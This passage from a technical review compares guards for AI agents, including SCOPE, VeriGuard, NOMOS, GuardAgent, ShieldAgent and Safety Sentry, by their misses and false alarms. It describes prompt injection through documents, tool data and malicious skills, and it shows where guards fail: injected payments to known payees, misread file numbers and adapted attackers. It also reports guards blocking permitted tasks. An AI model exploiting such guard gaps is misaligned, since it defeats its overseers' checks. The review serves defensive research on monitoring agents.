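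The best evidence for the claim is an experiment in which Mazza and Levi switched off both adversaries, leaving only the seed cases. They ran five searches with the adversaries and five without, using GPT-5.4 nano.

| Version | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversaries | 0.783 | 0.816 | 0.813 | 0.744 |
| With adversaries | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.865 | 0.782 |
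| One-sided *p*-value | 0.033 | not given | 0.005 | 0.045 |

The adversaries helped on three tasks, by about four test cases each on Coaching and Plan. Only the improvement on Plan has a *p*-value below 0.0125, the threshold set by a common correction for four comparisons. Even without adversaries, SCOPE was well ahead of the prompt optimisers on every task, so most of its advantage over them comes from dividing the policy and fitting the result to human-labelled cases, which is compatible with fitting the data.

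The final choice of program also depends on the data. If an exception in the policy applies to 2% of cases, a random seed set of 39 cases, the size used for Tile-match, has a 45% chance of including no example of it. An adversarial case might expose a program that mishandles the exception, but that program could still be chosen if it did slightly better on the seed set.

One of the published intermediate programs for Coaching contains a rule that is not in the policy. The policy requires "a single sentence", and the program's extraction function treats any semicolon as the start of a second one. The function also treats a full stop followed by a space and a capital letter as a sentence break, so it would count "Try Dr. Smith's stretch" as two sentences.

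The test cases cannot resolve the question either, because they come from the same collections as the seeds. A program fitted to the peculiarities of one collection would do well on both its seeds and its test cases. A fairer test would use cases from a different source, written by people who had read only the policy.

### Errors inherited from the labelling model

An adversarial case can teach the program only the teacher's interpretation of the policy. A published example from Escalation shows how much that interpretation can matter. The policy requires a handover to a person once the user has raised the same unresolved request three times. A turn does not count if it adds information that changes the situation.

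In the example, a customer asks for a refund because a blender has not arrived. The customer then checks the tracking page, reports that someone signed for the parcel, says they never received it, and asks for the refund again. After finding that nobody at the address has it, they ask a third time. The agent logs the report and does not escalate. The program counted three requests and marked the agent wrong. According to the accepted label, the second message had turned a lost parcel into a disputed delivery, so that message did not count and the agent was right.

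That reading is defensible, but so is the program's, since the customer wanted the same refund throughout. Once the case is in the pool, the search treats the program's reading as an error and favors a question that counts fewer repetitions. If the company had intended the program's reading, the revised guard would miss more conversations in which a frustrated customer should have reached a person.

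SCOPE's safeguard is that two readings of the policy must agree. Its strength depends on whether the readings go wrong independently. If each of two yes-or-no labels is wrong with probability *p*, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 10% and independent errors, 1.2% of the accepted cases would have the wrong label. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models, which would raise the share to 3.4%. That correlation is probably too low for SCOPE, where the same model gives both readings, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from one developer or with a common base. If the errors always coincided, the check would remove nothing and 10% of the accepted labels would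 be wrong.

Some of these errors would never count as failures, because the search registers an error only when the program disagrees with a label. If the executor and the teacher misread a clause in the same way, the program appears correct. Such shared misreadings may be fairly common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that large language models, even at high reasoning effort, repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheap model built for such judgments.

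*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates random labelling errors, which better training or settings can reduce, from systematic ones that arise because the task is ambiguous. The teacher can catch a random error on a second reading, but rereading cannot settle what an ambiguous clause was supposed to mean. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites research on finding names in text, in which real labelling errors were considerably harder to handle than simulated ones.

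A guard can avoid some errors of the model that labels its training data. In *BARRED*, GPT-5-mini agreed with only 73% of human labels on whether a text gave health advice, yet GPT-4.1 nano reached 89% after training on cases that GPT-5-mini had written and checked. The result depended on the checking, in which two judges had to accept each label after a third model defended it. A guard trained this way scored 0.85 on a human-labelled test, compared with 0.58 without any check and 0.53 when a single model criticised and revised its own cases. SCOPE's teacher is somewhere between these arrangements, because it is the same model as the adversary but does not see the adversary's label or reasoning.

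Choosing the final program by its accuracy on human labels gives some further protection, because a program that has learned a misreading of the policy loses accuracy on any seed case that shows the intended reading. But the seed set is small, so it may contain no such case, just as it may miss a rare exception.

Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program's correctness depends on the teacher's reading of the policy. They do not report how often Opus 4.8 agrees with the human labels, although they could have measured this on the seed cases with little extra work. Hossain and colleagues recommend this kind of check, using a small set of trusted examples to estimate a judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. The writers of a new policy could also label a sample of the adversarial cases themselves. Where they disagree with one another, the policy needs rewriting before any search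 can produce a reliable guard.

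## VeriGuard and NOMOS: guards checked by formal verification

SCOPE tests each candidate guard on a pool of cases, so a mistake that no case exposes stays in the program. Formal verification instead checks, for every possible input, that code meets a specification of what it must do. The VeriGuard system has a language model write this specification from a user's request. NOMOS, a later system, uses much simpler checks to find rules that could never work as intended.

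### What a proof about a guard establishes

Suppose a company wants its agent to send email only to company addresses, which end in `@example.com`. A guard for this rule could receive the list of recipients and return true to allow the email:

```
def policy(recipients):
    return is_company(recipients[0])
```

The function `is_company` checks the ending of one address. The specification has two parts. The precondition is what the guard may assume about its input, in this case that the list contains at least one address. The postcondition is what must be true when the guard finishes, in this case that it returns true exactly when every address on the list is a company address. The whole claim is a Hoare triple:

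{precondition} code {postcondition}

It means that if the precondition holds at the start, the code will finish and the postcondition will then hold.

A verifier translates the code and both conditions into logic, then looks for an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. For this guard, one such input is `["ana@example.com", "bob@other.com"]`. The code reads only the first address and returns true, although the postcondition requires false. This input is a counterexample, and it points to the repair:

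```
    return all(is_company(r) for r in recipients)
```

The verifier can now prove the triple for lists of any length, which no finite set of tests could do. The proof depends on the precondition, so it does not apply if other software passes the guard an empty list.

The word "exactly" in the postcondition also matters. A weaker postcondition would require only that every address is a company address whenever the guard returns true. A guard that blocks all email satisfies that condition, so proving the weaker postcondition rules out misses but not false alarms.

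### How VeriGuard writes and proves a guard

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system from Google that starts with a request in ordinary language, such as the email rule above, and a description of the agent. It then works in four stages:

1. **Drafting.** A language model writes a policy function in Python and lists the arguments it needs. Separately, a model turns the same request into logical statements that the function must satisfy.
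2. **Clarifying.** A model looks for ambiguities and hidden assumptions and asks the user about them. For the email rule, it might ask whether contractors count as part of the company. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible answers.
3. **Testing.** A model writes ordinary software tests, including unusual inputs such as empty strings, and revises the function until it passes them all.
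4. **Verifying.** A model rewrites the logical statements as preconditions and postconditions for Nagini, an existing verifier for Python. If the proof fails, the model receives a counterexample or an error trace, revises the code or the conditions, and tries again.

This is the counterexample loop of CEGIS with a real verifier, except that a language model supplies the specification. Testing and verifying both stop after a fixed number of attempts. The paper does not explain what happens to a policy that still fails by then, or report how many policies Nagini verified.

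Letting the model revise the conditions is sometimes right, because the model may have mistranslated the request. But the model can also weaken the conditions to make the proof easier. In the email example, changing "every address" to "the first address" in the postcondition would make the faulty guard provable.

### Checks while the agent runs

The verified function needs well-defined arguments, such as a list of addresses, but an agent's data may be free text, so before each action a language model reads the agent's input and output and fills in the arguments. For example, if the user asks the agent to write to a colleague by name, the model must find the address the agent looked up. The Python function then returns a decision and a reason. The proof does not cover the model that supplies the function's arguments.

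Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to a violation. They used Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents through the user's prompt, tool results, stored memories and hidden triggers in planning instructions. These are the averages with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Attack success | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
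| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Asking for a new plan helps the agent finish its work, but without a block the agent can carry out the unsafe action anyway.

### Did the proofs make VeriGuard safer?

The main test used the combined response with four agent models. It also included a direct judge, a language model that received the same information as VeriGuard and classified each action as complying with the policy or violating it.

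| Agent model | Attack success, no guard | Tasks completed, no guard | Tasks completed, direct judge | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 46.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

(For the direct judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, the table gives the averages of its four published scores. The averages printed in the paper, 40.2% and 44.6%, do not match those scores.)

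VeriGuard and the direct judge both reduced attack success to zero with every model, so stopping these attacks did not require a proof. The agent completed more tasks with VeriGuard, but this may be due to how VeriGuard responds to violations. When VeriGuard only blocked the tool call, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 44.6% of tasks, slightly fewer than with the direct judge. The paper does not specify what the agent was told after the judge blocked an action. If the agent received no explanation, the comparison mainly shows the value of telling an agent which rule it broke.

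Miculicich and colleagues also tested VeriGuard by adding its stages one at a time. The drafted code alone cut attack success from 53.5% to about 10%, and the next stages brought it to zero before the Nagini verifier ran. Verification had no successful attacks left to prevent, so this benchmark cannot show whether the proofs made the agent safer.

Two other benchmarks test whether a guard enforces limits on what particular users may do. VeriGuard made no errors on questions about hospital databases. On web tasks, it caught 99% to 100% of forbidden actions, depending on the model, but 5% to 9% of the actions it blocked were permitted. Because the code is proved to meet its conditions, these false alarms must have another source, such as a wrong condition or a wrongly extracted argument.

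### How NOMOS compiles a written policy

*NOMOS* compiles a company's policy into rules that run without a language model. Each rule contains a predicate, the tools it applies to, and the policy sentence it enforces. A "forbidden" rule blocks a tool while the rule's predicate is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks it until the predicate is true. If a fact the predicate depends on is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through, while a precondition rule blocks it. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

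People first write the predicates (34 for three customer-service settings) and list the tools that can satisfy each predicate and the arguments it reads. The compiler splits the policy into clauses and has a small open-weight model propose rules for each clause five times. Ordinary code then checks the proposals, repairs or rejects faulty ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five samples support.

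At run time, the guard accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If a malicious document claims that the user has approved a transfer, the guard does not count this as approval. A real confirmation covers only one change, so the agent has to ask again before the next.

### What NOMOS verifies

NOMOS uses no theorem prover. Its checks compare the names in a rule with the lists of tools, predicates and arguments, which takes milliseconds. The table gives the number of faulty proposals among 79 for an airline and 53 for a retailer:

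| Property checked | Example of a failure | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule does not block the tools needed to satisfy it | Requiring identification before the tools that identify a customer | 0 | 4 |
| Some available tool can satisfy the predicate | Requiring a login where no login tool exists | 5 | 0 |
| The tool accepts an argument that the predicate reads | Attaching an insurance rule to the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
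| Confirmation rules cover only tools that change something | Asking for approval to look up a flight | 5 | 0 |
| The rule applies to specific tools | Attaching a narrow rule to every tool | 11 | 2 |

NOMOS also rejects unknown tools and predicates, and detects pairs of rules that require contradictory states before the same tool can run. After it merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

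The retail policy requires the agent to identify each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the only two tools that could identify anyone, so the agent would have been unable to do any work. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. In a separate experiment without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

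The checks can still miss deadlocks between rules. Two rules can each block the tool that would satisfy the other, and NOMOS will accept both because it checks each rule for deadlocks separately. The checks also cannot establish that a rule means the same as its policy sentence.

### NOMOS's measured errors

The developers tested NOMOS on τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, and counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The share of executed changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline setting and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail setting. Task success on a single attempt did not change significantly in either setting.

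These shares leave out the actions that the guard blocked, so they are not miss rates. In a replay of the unguarded runs, NOMOS's rules blocked 228 of the 234 airline violations and 151 of the 188 retail violations, which gives estimated miss rates of about 3% and 20%.

A second test used AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the developers wrote a policy for each group of tasks, with some knowledge of the attacks.

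| Tasks | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, NOMOS | Harmless tasks completed, no guard | Harmless tasks completed, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack messages | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The rules mostly require the user to have named the target of an action, such as a channel, a person or a web address. This stops an agent from following an attacker's instructions to contact someone new. It also blocks legitimate tasks in which the agent has to find the target by reading, and these are common in the Slack group.

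The zero for banking leaves out some misses. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made an injected payment to someone already in the user's transaction history, which the policy allows. The benchmark did not count these as successful attacks because the money did not go to the attacker.

### Errors that a proof cannot remove

The repaired email guard from the start of this section can still make both kinds of error. Suppose the agent proposes to send a list of customers to `partners@example.com`, a mailing list that forwards messages to outside firms. The address has the right ending, so the guard allows the email and private data leave the company. If the agent proposes to send a holiday schedule to `li@example-labs.com`, which belongs to an employee of a subsidiary, the guard blocks this harmless email. In both cases the guard meets its specification, as the verifier proved, but the specification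 relies on the ending of an address to determine who will read the message.

NOMOS's tests contain real examples of this error in translating the policy. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced the reverse, a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every static check. The developers caught it by replaying recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. This replay flags a rule only if it would block at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, so it can miss narrower mistakes.

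One such mistake remained in the airline rules. The compiler turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that also blocked changes of cabin, which the policy permits. The developers' hand-written reference rules had the same fault and so counted these permitted changes as violations. Only a review of individual transcripts exposed the false alarms.

VeriGuard, like SCOPE, is open to shared misreadings. Models write both the code and the conditions from one request, so the same mistake can appear in both, and Nagini can then prove that the code satisfies the wrong conditions. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a person checking the conditions, but VeriGuard can also run without that check.

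A proof also offers no protection where a rule is missing. In the retail test, 21 of the 40 violations that got past NOMOS involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One limits where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. A program could easily check both. The compiler had proposed rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy, though some omissions are unavoidable because code cannot enforce every requirement.

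Finally, a guard can apply a correct rule to false facts. In two AgentDojo runs, *NOMOS* wrongly treated the list numbers 1 and 2 in the user's request as the names of files 1 and 2, so it let the agent delete those files on an attacker's instructions. VeriGuard could make a comparable mistake if its extraction model missed a recipient in the blind-copy field, because the proved function would then check an incomplete list of recipients.

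Better evidence does not always reduce both kinds of error. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) used logical rules in *ToolGuardian* to decide which tools an agent may install, and tested them on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants. Adding facts from the tools' source code exposed more dangerous behaviour, but also made the rules reject more of the harmless tools.

### Vulnerabilities in generated guard code

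A guard can create a security problem even when its decisions are right. For example, a guard that correctly blocks an email containing a password could write the password to a log that other people can read. A postcondition that covers only the guard's decision would not rule this out.

In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in EVOLVE, a system that writes new guards as it encounters new risks. Each guard is a Python function that reads a request and a proposed action and returns true if it detects a risk. EVOLVE stores these functions and merges new ones with similar older ones, so a flaw in one guard could spread to later versions.

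On average, more than 20% of the guards newly generated by DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4o contained vulnerabilities. The share reached 50% among GPT-4o's guards for smart devices. Both models had been instructed to avoid the ten types of vulnerability the study looked for, such as letting an attacker insert system commands or storing sensitive data unencrypted.

EVOLVE therefore audits each guard before storing it. It runs the guard in an isolated or simulated environment, then has a language model inspect the code and the results for the ten types of vulnerability. If the guard fails, a model repairs it and the audit repeats, up to three times. EVOLVE discards guards that still fail. In one group of programming tasks, the audit reduced the share of vulnerable guards from 44.8% to 8.2%.

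These figures rely on a language model's judgement of which guards were vulnerable. Yang and colleagues had security researchers inspect 360 guards from before the repairs and 360 from after, without seeing the model's verdicts:

| Guards inspected | Model found vulnerable | Researchers found vulnerable | Both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 before repair | 89 (25%) | 86 (24%) | 74 |
| 360 after repair | 25 (7%) | 26 (7%) | 20 |

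The totals match closely, which supports both the initial rate and the improvement, but the model was less reliable on individual guards. Before repair, 15 of its 89 findings were unconfirmed, and it missed 12 of the 86 guards that the researchers considered vulnerable.

One of the study's examples, about a guard that checks emails containing medical or genetic data, also looks like a false finding. According to the paper, the guard's first version wrote sensitive information to a log and contained a faulty search pattern for the encryption standard S/MIME. But the published code does not write to a log, and in Python the original pattern and its replacement match the same text.

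The repaired guard still has a more serious weakness. It treats an email as protected if the proposed action contains any of several words, including "encrypt", "secure" and "verify". An unencrypted email with the subject "Secure results" would therefore pass this check.

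## Synthesised guards compared with hand-written rules and learned classifiers

A guard's error rates depend heavily on the test cases, so the most informative comparisons run several guards on the same cases. Few studies do this, and most of those give one guard an advantage, such as training data the others lacked.

### GuardAgent: new checking code for each request

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, describe a guard that writes a fresh program for every request it checks. Suppose a hospital administrator asks a records agent for a patient's lab results, and hospital policy bars administrators from the `lab` database. GuardAgent then works in four steps:

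1. It retrieves the most similar past case from its memory, measured by how many single-character edits separate the texts.
2. A language model reads the policy, the request, the agent's log and the past case. It writes a plan, which is to find the user's role, list the databases the agent used, and compare them with the role's permissions.
3. The model turns the plan into Python code, using functions that people have supplied.
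4. Software runs the code, which denies access and names the `lab` database.

GuardAgent writes its code only after a request arrives, so nobody can review it in advance. It also does not search for a guard by testing rival programs against labelled cases. In the hospital test, the log already contains the agent's answer, so the guard can withhold that answer but cannot stop the database query, and it would act too late if the agent had deleted something.

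Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on 316 hospital requests, 162 of them forbidden, and on 200 web tasks. Half of the web tasks broke one of six rules, such as a ban on renting a car without a driving licence. They compared it with three alternatives. What they call "hardcoded safety rules" are English instructions in the agent's own prompt, with no program to enforce them. The prompted judge is a language model that received the policy and worked examples but wrote no code. Llama Guard is Meta's trained filter for harmful text. The published precision and recall give these error counts:

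| Model | Guard | Hospital misses (of 162) | Hospital false alarms (of 154) | Web misses (of 100) | Web false alarms (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Instructions to the agent | 15 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted judge | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | GuardAgent | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instructions to the agent | 29 | 9 | 61 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted judge | 5 | 0 | 37 | 2 |
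| Llama 3.3 70B | GuardAgent | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard | 157 | 0 | 98 | 0 |

Llama Guard missed 255 of the 262 forbidden cases because it looks for content such as violent threats, and a request for lab results contains none. It is a reasonable filter for harmful text, its intended job, and *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured its average F1 on tests of such text at 75%. Its failure here is very weak evidence about classifiers trained to judge agents' actions.

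The prompted judge is a much stronger baseline. It was nearly as accurate as GuardAgent on the hospital requests, and the two made opposite errors with GPT-4. GuardAgent had a larger advantage on the web tasks, although with Llama 3.3 it also raised six more false alarms than the judge.

In one published case, a nurse's question required both the `medication` and `diagnosis` databases, but nurses may not read `diagnosis`. The judge wrongly added `diagnosis` to the nurse's permitted list and allowed the request. GuardAgent's code could not make this mistake because it compared the names with a fixed list. But a model still has to identify which rule applies. With GPT-4, GuardAgent did worst on a rule about films, music and video, because it often failed to connect the task with the rule.

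GuardAgent also depends on human-written code and examples. When Xiang and colleagues removed the relevant functions and the coding examples, its accuracy on the hospital requests fell from 98.7% to 90.8%. The prompted judge, which kept its worked examples, scored 97.5%.

The paper also claims that GuardAgent never reduced the agents' performance on permitted tasks, reporting 100% in every setting. But a wrongly denied task counts against this figure under the paper's definition, so the eight false alarms with Llama 3.3 mean it can be at most 92% on the web tasks.

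### AgentSpec and TS-Guard against the same malicious skills

The SkillSonar experiments are a rare case in which explicit rules and a trained guard were tested against the same attacks. Yang and colleagues connected AgentSpec to Claude Code's hooks and let its rules use earlier steps of the trace. TS-Guard, the trained guard, judges each tool call using the user's request and the history, and gives the agent feedback for making a new plan.

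AgentSpec stopped more attacks than TS-Guard in the four families that SkillSonar's search had used, but fewer in the two held-out families. With only one run each, the reversal may be chance. It could also plausibly be because rules that match commands are poorly suited to the held-out families. Yang and colleagues held those families out because their violations often depend on the meaning of the task and involve no obviously dangerous command.

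SkillSonar beat both, but its search had learned from similar attacks, and the paper mentions no such training for TS-Guard. The researchers did know TS-Guard well, since two of them had helped develop it.

AgentSpec was also the most disruptive. On tasks with a malicious skill from the first four families, it lowered the agent's utility from 0.829 to 0.581, while SkillSonar lowered it to 0.815. The paper does not give AgentSpec's rules, so a poor choice of rules may explain the loss.

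### ShieldAgent's weighted rules

ShieldAgent combines explicit rules with trained components. To build it, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o extract rules from policy documents and write them in temporal logic, a notation that can express the order of events. GPT-4o then split compound rules, made vague ones more concrete and merged duplicates. ShieldAgent groups the resulting rules into "rule circuits" by the action they govern.

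When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the circuit for that action and determines which of the circuit's predicates are true. To do so, it can search the trace, ask a model a yes-or-no question or call a content filter. Code then checks each rule.

A broken rule does not always block the action, because each rule *r* has a learned weight θᵣ. With the facts of the situation held fixed, the probability that the circuit assigns to taking action *a* is

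P(*a*) = exp(Σ θᵣ) / Z

where the sum covers the rules that would be satisfied if the agent took the action. P(¬*a*), for not taking it, has the same form, and Z makes the two add up to 1. ShieldAgent allows the action if

P(*a*) − P(¬*a*) ≥ ε

Suppose an agent wants to delete a project. One rule requires the user's confirmation and has a weight of 2, and another requires a recent backup and has a weight of 0.5. Doing nothing satisfies both rules, for a total weight of 2.5.

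| Situation | Weight satisfied by deleting | P(*a*) | P(*a*) − P(¬*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed and backed up | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Confirmed, no backup | 2.0 | 0.38 | −0.24 |
| Backed up, not confirmed | 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.76 |

With ε = 0, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion in the last two situations. With ε = −0.5, it allows the deletion when the backup is missing but blocks it when the confirmation is missing. Raising ε therefore reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Chen and colleagues introduced weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute would block too many safe actions.

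The main test used recorded traces of a web agent under two types of attack, and the figures below are averages across the two. The miss rates are estimated from the published accuracy, assuming that half of the traces are unsafe.

| Guard | False-alarm rate | Estimated miss rate | Broken rules identified | Seconds per trace | GPT-4o calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole policy | 7.1% | 44% | 31.5% | 6.5 | 1 |
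| One prompt per rule | 16.6% | 20% | 72.0% | 77.7 | 29.3 |
| GuardAgent | 12.5% | 21% | 63.0% | 60.5 | 14.2 |
| ShieldAgent | 4.8% | 13% | 90.1% | 32.5 | 10.4 |

ShieldAgent had the lowest error rates of both kinds. The "recall of 90.1%" in its abstract is the share of broken rules that it identified, not the share of unsafe traces that it caught. The abstract also reports 64.7% fewer model calls and 58.2% less time, but these figures are relative to the slowest baseline, which checks one rule at a time. ShieldAgent took five times as long as a single prompt.

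The baselines used GPT-4o without further training. ShieldAgent also used its learned weights and two small models that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned to search traces and answer yes-or-no questions. The results do not separate the value of the rules from that of this training.

Results on live runs were much weaker than those on recorded traces. Chen and colleagues had each guard check a web agent's actions and send it feedback, then measured the share of the agent's successful tasks that complied with policy. Averaged over six websites, this share was 45% without a guard, 54% with GuardAgent and 64% with ShieldAgent. In the remaining 36%, the agent may have ignored ShieldAgent's feedback, or ShieldAgent may have missed violations that the recorded traces did not contain.

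### Small classifiers trained for one policy

*BARRED* offers a cheaper way to train a classifier for a particular policy. Mazza and Levi produce training cases without human labels, first having a model list the ways cases can vary. For a rule about users who repeat themselves, one variation is a repeated message with a single word changed, which reverses its meaning. The model then writes a borderline case with a chosen label, and revises the case unless two judges both accept the label.

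These are the accuracies on human-labelled tests of GPT-4.1 nano, before and after fine-tuning, and of GPT-5-mini, the larger model that wrote the training cases:

| Task | GPT-4.1 nano | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Employees' locations | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Research plans | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Health advice | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

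The fine-tuned model and GPT-5-mini differ by at most about three test cases on each of the first three tasks, and the fine-tuned model is clearly better only on the health task. Training mostly transferred the larger model's accuracy to a cheaper one. The 3-billion-parameter model scored below GPT-5-mini on three of the four tasks, including research plans (0.87 against 0.92), although the paper concludes that even models of this size consistently match or outperform much larger ones.

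Only the research-plan task concerns an agent's proposed work, and the results do not separate misses from false alarms. An accuracy of 0.93 on 82 valid and 82 invalid plans is consistent with missing up to about 14% of the invalid ones.

### Safety Sentry: execute, ask or refuse

A guard that can only allow or block an action has no good option when the right choice depends on what the user wants. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. An over-ask, where the guard asks about an action it should have executed, is a false alarm. An under-ask, where it executes an action it should have asked about, is a miss.

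The researchers ran agents on nine real office applications, including a code host, a password manager and a medical records system, all filled with invented data. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements. They also added relabelled cases from existing benchmarks. The training set has 7,767 steps and the main test set has 1,436.

| Guard | Correct overall | Refused when it should | Over-asks | Under-asks |
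|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 52.0% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 3.7% | 57.8% |
| Safety Sentry's base model, untrained | 52.0% | 56.1% | 23.0% | 47.0% |

The base model's improvement from 52% to 91% is the strongest evidence in this comparison for a trained guard. Safety Sentry's lead over the large models is harder to interpret, because they had no training on these labels. The boundary between "execute" and "ask" is partly the researchers' choice, and Safety Sentry had thousands of examples of it. A fairer test would give the large models some of those examples.

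Safety Sentry can also take account of preferences a user has stated in advance. The test cases come in pairs that differ only in a note about these preferences, and the note changes the right answer. Safety Sentry was correct on 88.4% of cases without the note and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. A hand-written rule could handle such a note only if someone had written a predicate for that preference.

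The researchers excluded the email service from training to test Safety Sentry on new kinds of action. On email actions, its accuracy was 85.4%, and its over-ask rate rose to 16.5%. Its under-ask rate rose less, to 7.7%, so most of the extra errors were unnecessary questions. GPT-5.5 had the same under-ask rate but an over-ask rate of 30.9%.

The paper also reports that Safety Sentry beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 4.5 percentage points on the email service, but the two results may not be comparable. The published accuracies are consistent with a test of 198 steps. The over-ask rates for Safety Sentry and GPT-5.5 are consistent with 97 steps labelled "execute", but the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 is consistent with 78. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have been scored against a different version of the labels.

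### Speed, stability and correction

Explicit rules are by far the fastest guards. AgentSpec's checks took a few milliseconds, and AutoSpec produces rules in the same form. Safety Sentry needed 1.57 seconds per step on one graphics processor, adding 42% to the agent's own time. Writing out reasoning takes even longer. In tests on text prompts, Kazemi Rad and colleagues found that their AdaGuard model took 2.6 seconds when it gave only verdicts and 11.6 seconds when it explained every one, while its average F1 rose only from 89.3% to 89.7%.

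This speed advantage disappears when a rule depends on a model to fill in its predicates. ShieldAgent and GuardAgent each made ten or more calls to GPT-4o per trace. SCOPE's programs also call a model, but they use a cheap one and came close to the accuracy of large judges at a fraction of the cost.

A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same facts. GuardAgent's code does too once it is written, but the model may write different code if the same request is repeated. A trained classifier can also be consistent if it always outputs the most probable answer, but a small change in wording may change that answer.

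If a guard built from explicit rules wrongly blocks the deletion of `/tmp/build`, an engineer can find the rule that fired, add an exception and rerun the old test cases. With a BARRED classifier, the engineer would have to change the training data, retrain the model and check whether its other decisions had changed. A prompted judge is easier to edit, but a new sentence in its prompt can affect unrelated decisions.

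Chen and colleagues give Safety Sentry one quick adjustment. If the model's most probable answer is not "refuse", the guard compares the probabilities of the other two:

*q* = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

The guard executes the action if *q* is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise asks. An operator can raise τ without retraining, which reduces under-asks but increases over-asks. The best balance between the two was at τ = 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing service. Adjusting τ changes how cautious the guard is overall, but it cannot correct one mistaken judgement without affecting similar decisions.

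Rules and classifiers also fail differently when an agent gains a new tool. Rules written for specific tools don't apply to the new one, so every dangerous use of it is a miss. If the rules permit only listed tools, every legitimate use is a false alarm. A classifier still produces a verdict, and Safety Sentry's results on email suggest that such verdicts can be useful, although less accurate than on familiar tools.

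### Published rates that cannot be ranked

The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode shows how much a published error rate depends on the test. Its miss rate ranged from 5.7% on synthetic attempts to leak data to 81% in the independent stress test. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 0.4% on ordinary calls to about 20% in the same stress test (22 of 111 safe actions). The tests may have used different versions of the classifier, but the choice of cases probably explains most of the variation.

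These are still the most relevant figures for a product in daily use, because the 0.4% comes from real work rather than from safe cases that researchers selected. The classifier's false alarm rate of 0.4% can't be compared directly with ShieldAgent's 4.8%, because Anthropic counted individual calls and Chen and colleagues counted whole traces. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.4% per call would produce at least one false alarm in 4.7% of traces with 12 calls.

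The reported catch rates for unsafe behaviour also use different units. ShieldAgent's 90.1% is measured over broken rules, Safety Sentry's 92.7% over steps it should refuse, and AutoSpec's recall over traces. SkillSonar's attack success rate depends partly on whether the agent would have carried out the attack without a guard. Precision and F1 also change with the share of unsafe cases, which differs between tests.

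The tests also used different kinds of attackers. Most of the malicious skills in SkillSonar's tests were written to defeat an agent with no guard. When attackers could adapt to SkillSonar, they succeeded about twice as often as in the main GLM-5 tests. None of the other guards in this comparison faced an attacker that had adapted to it.

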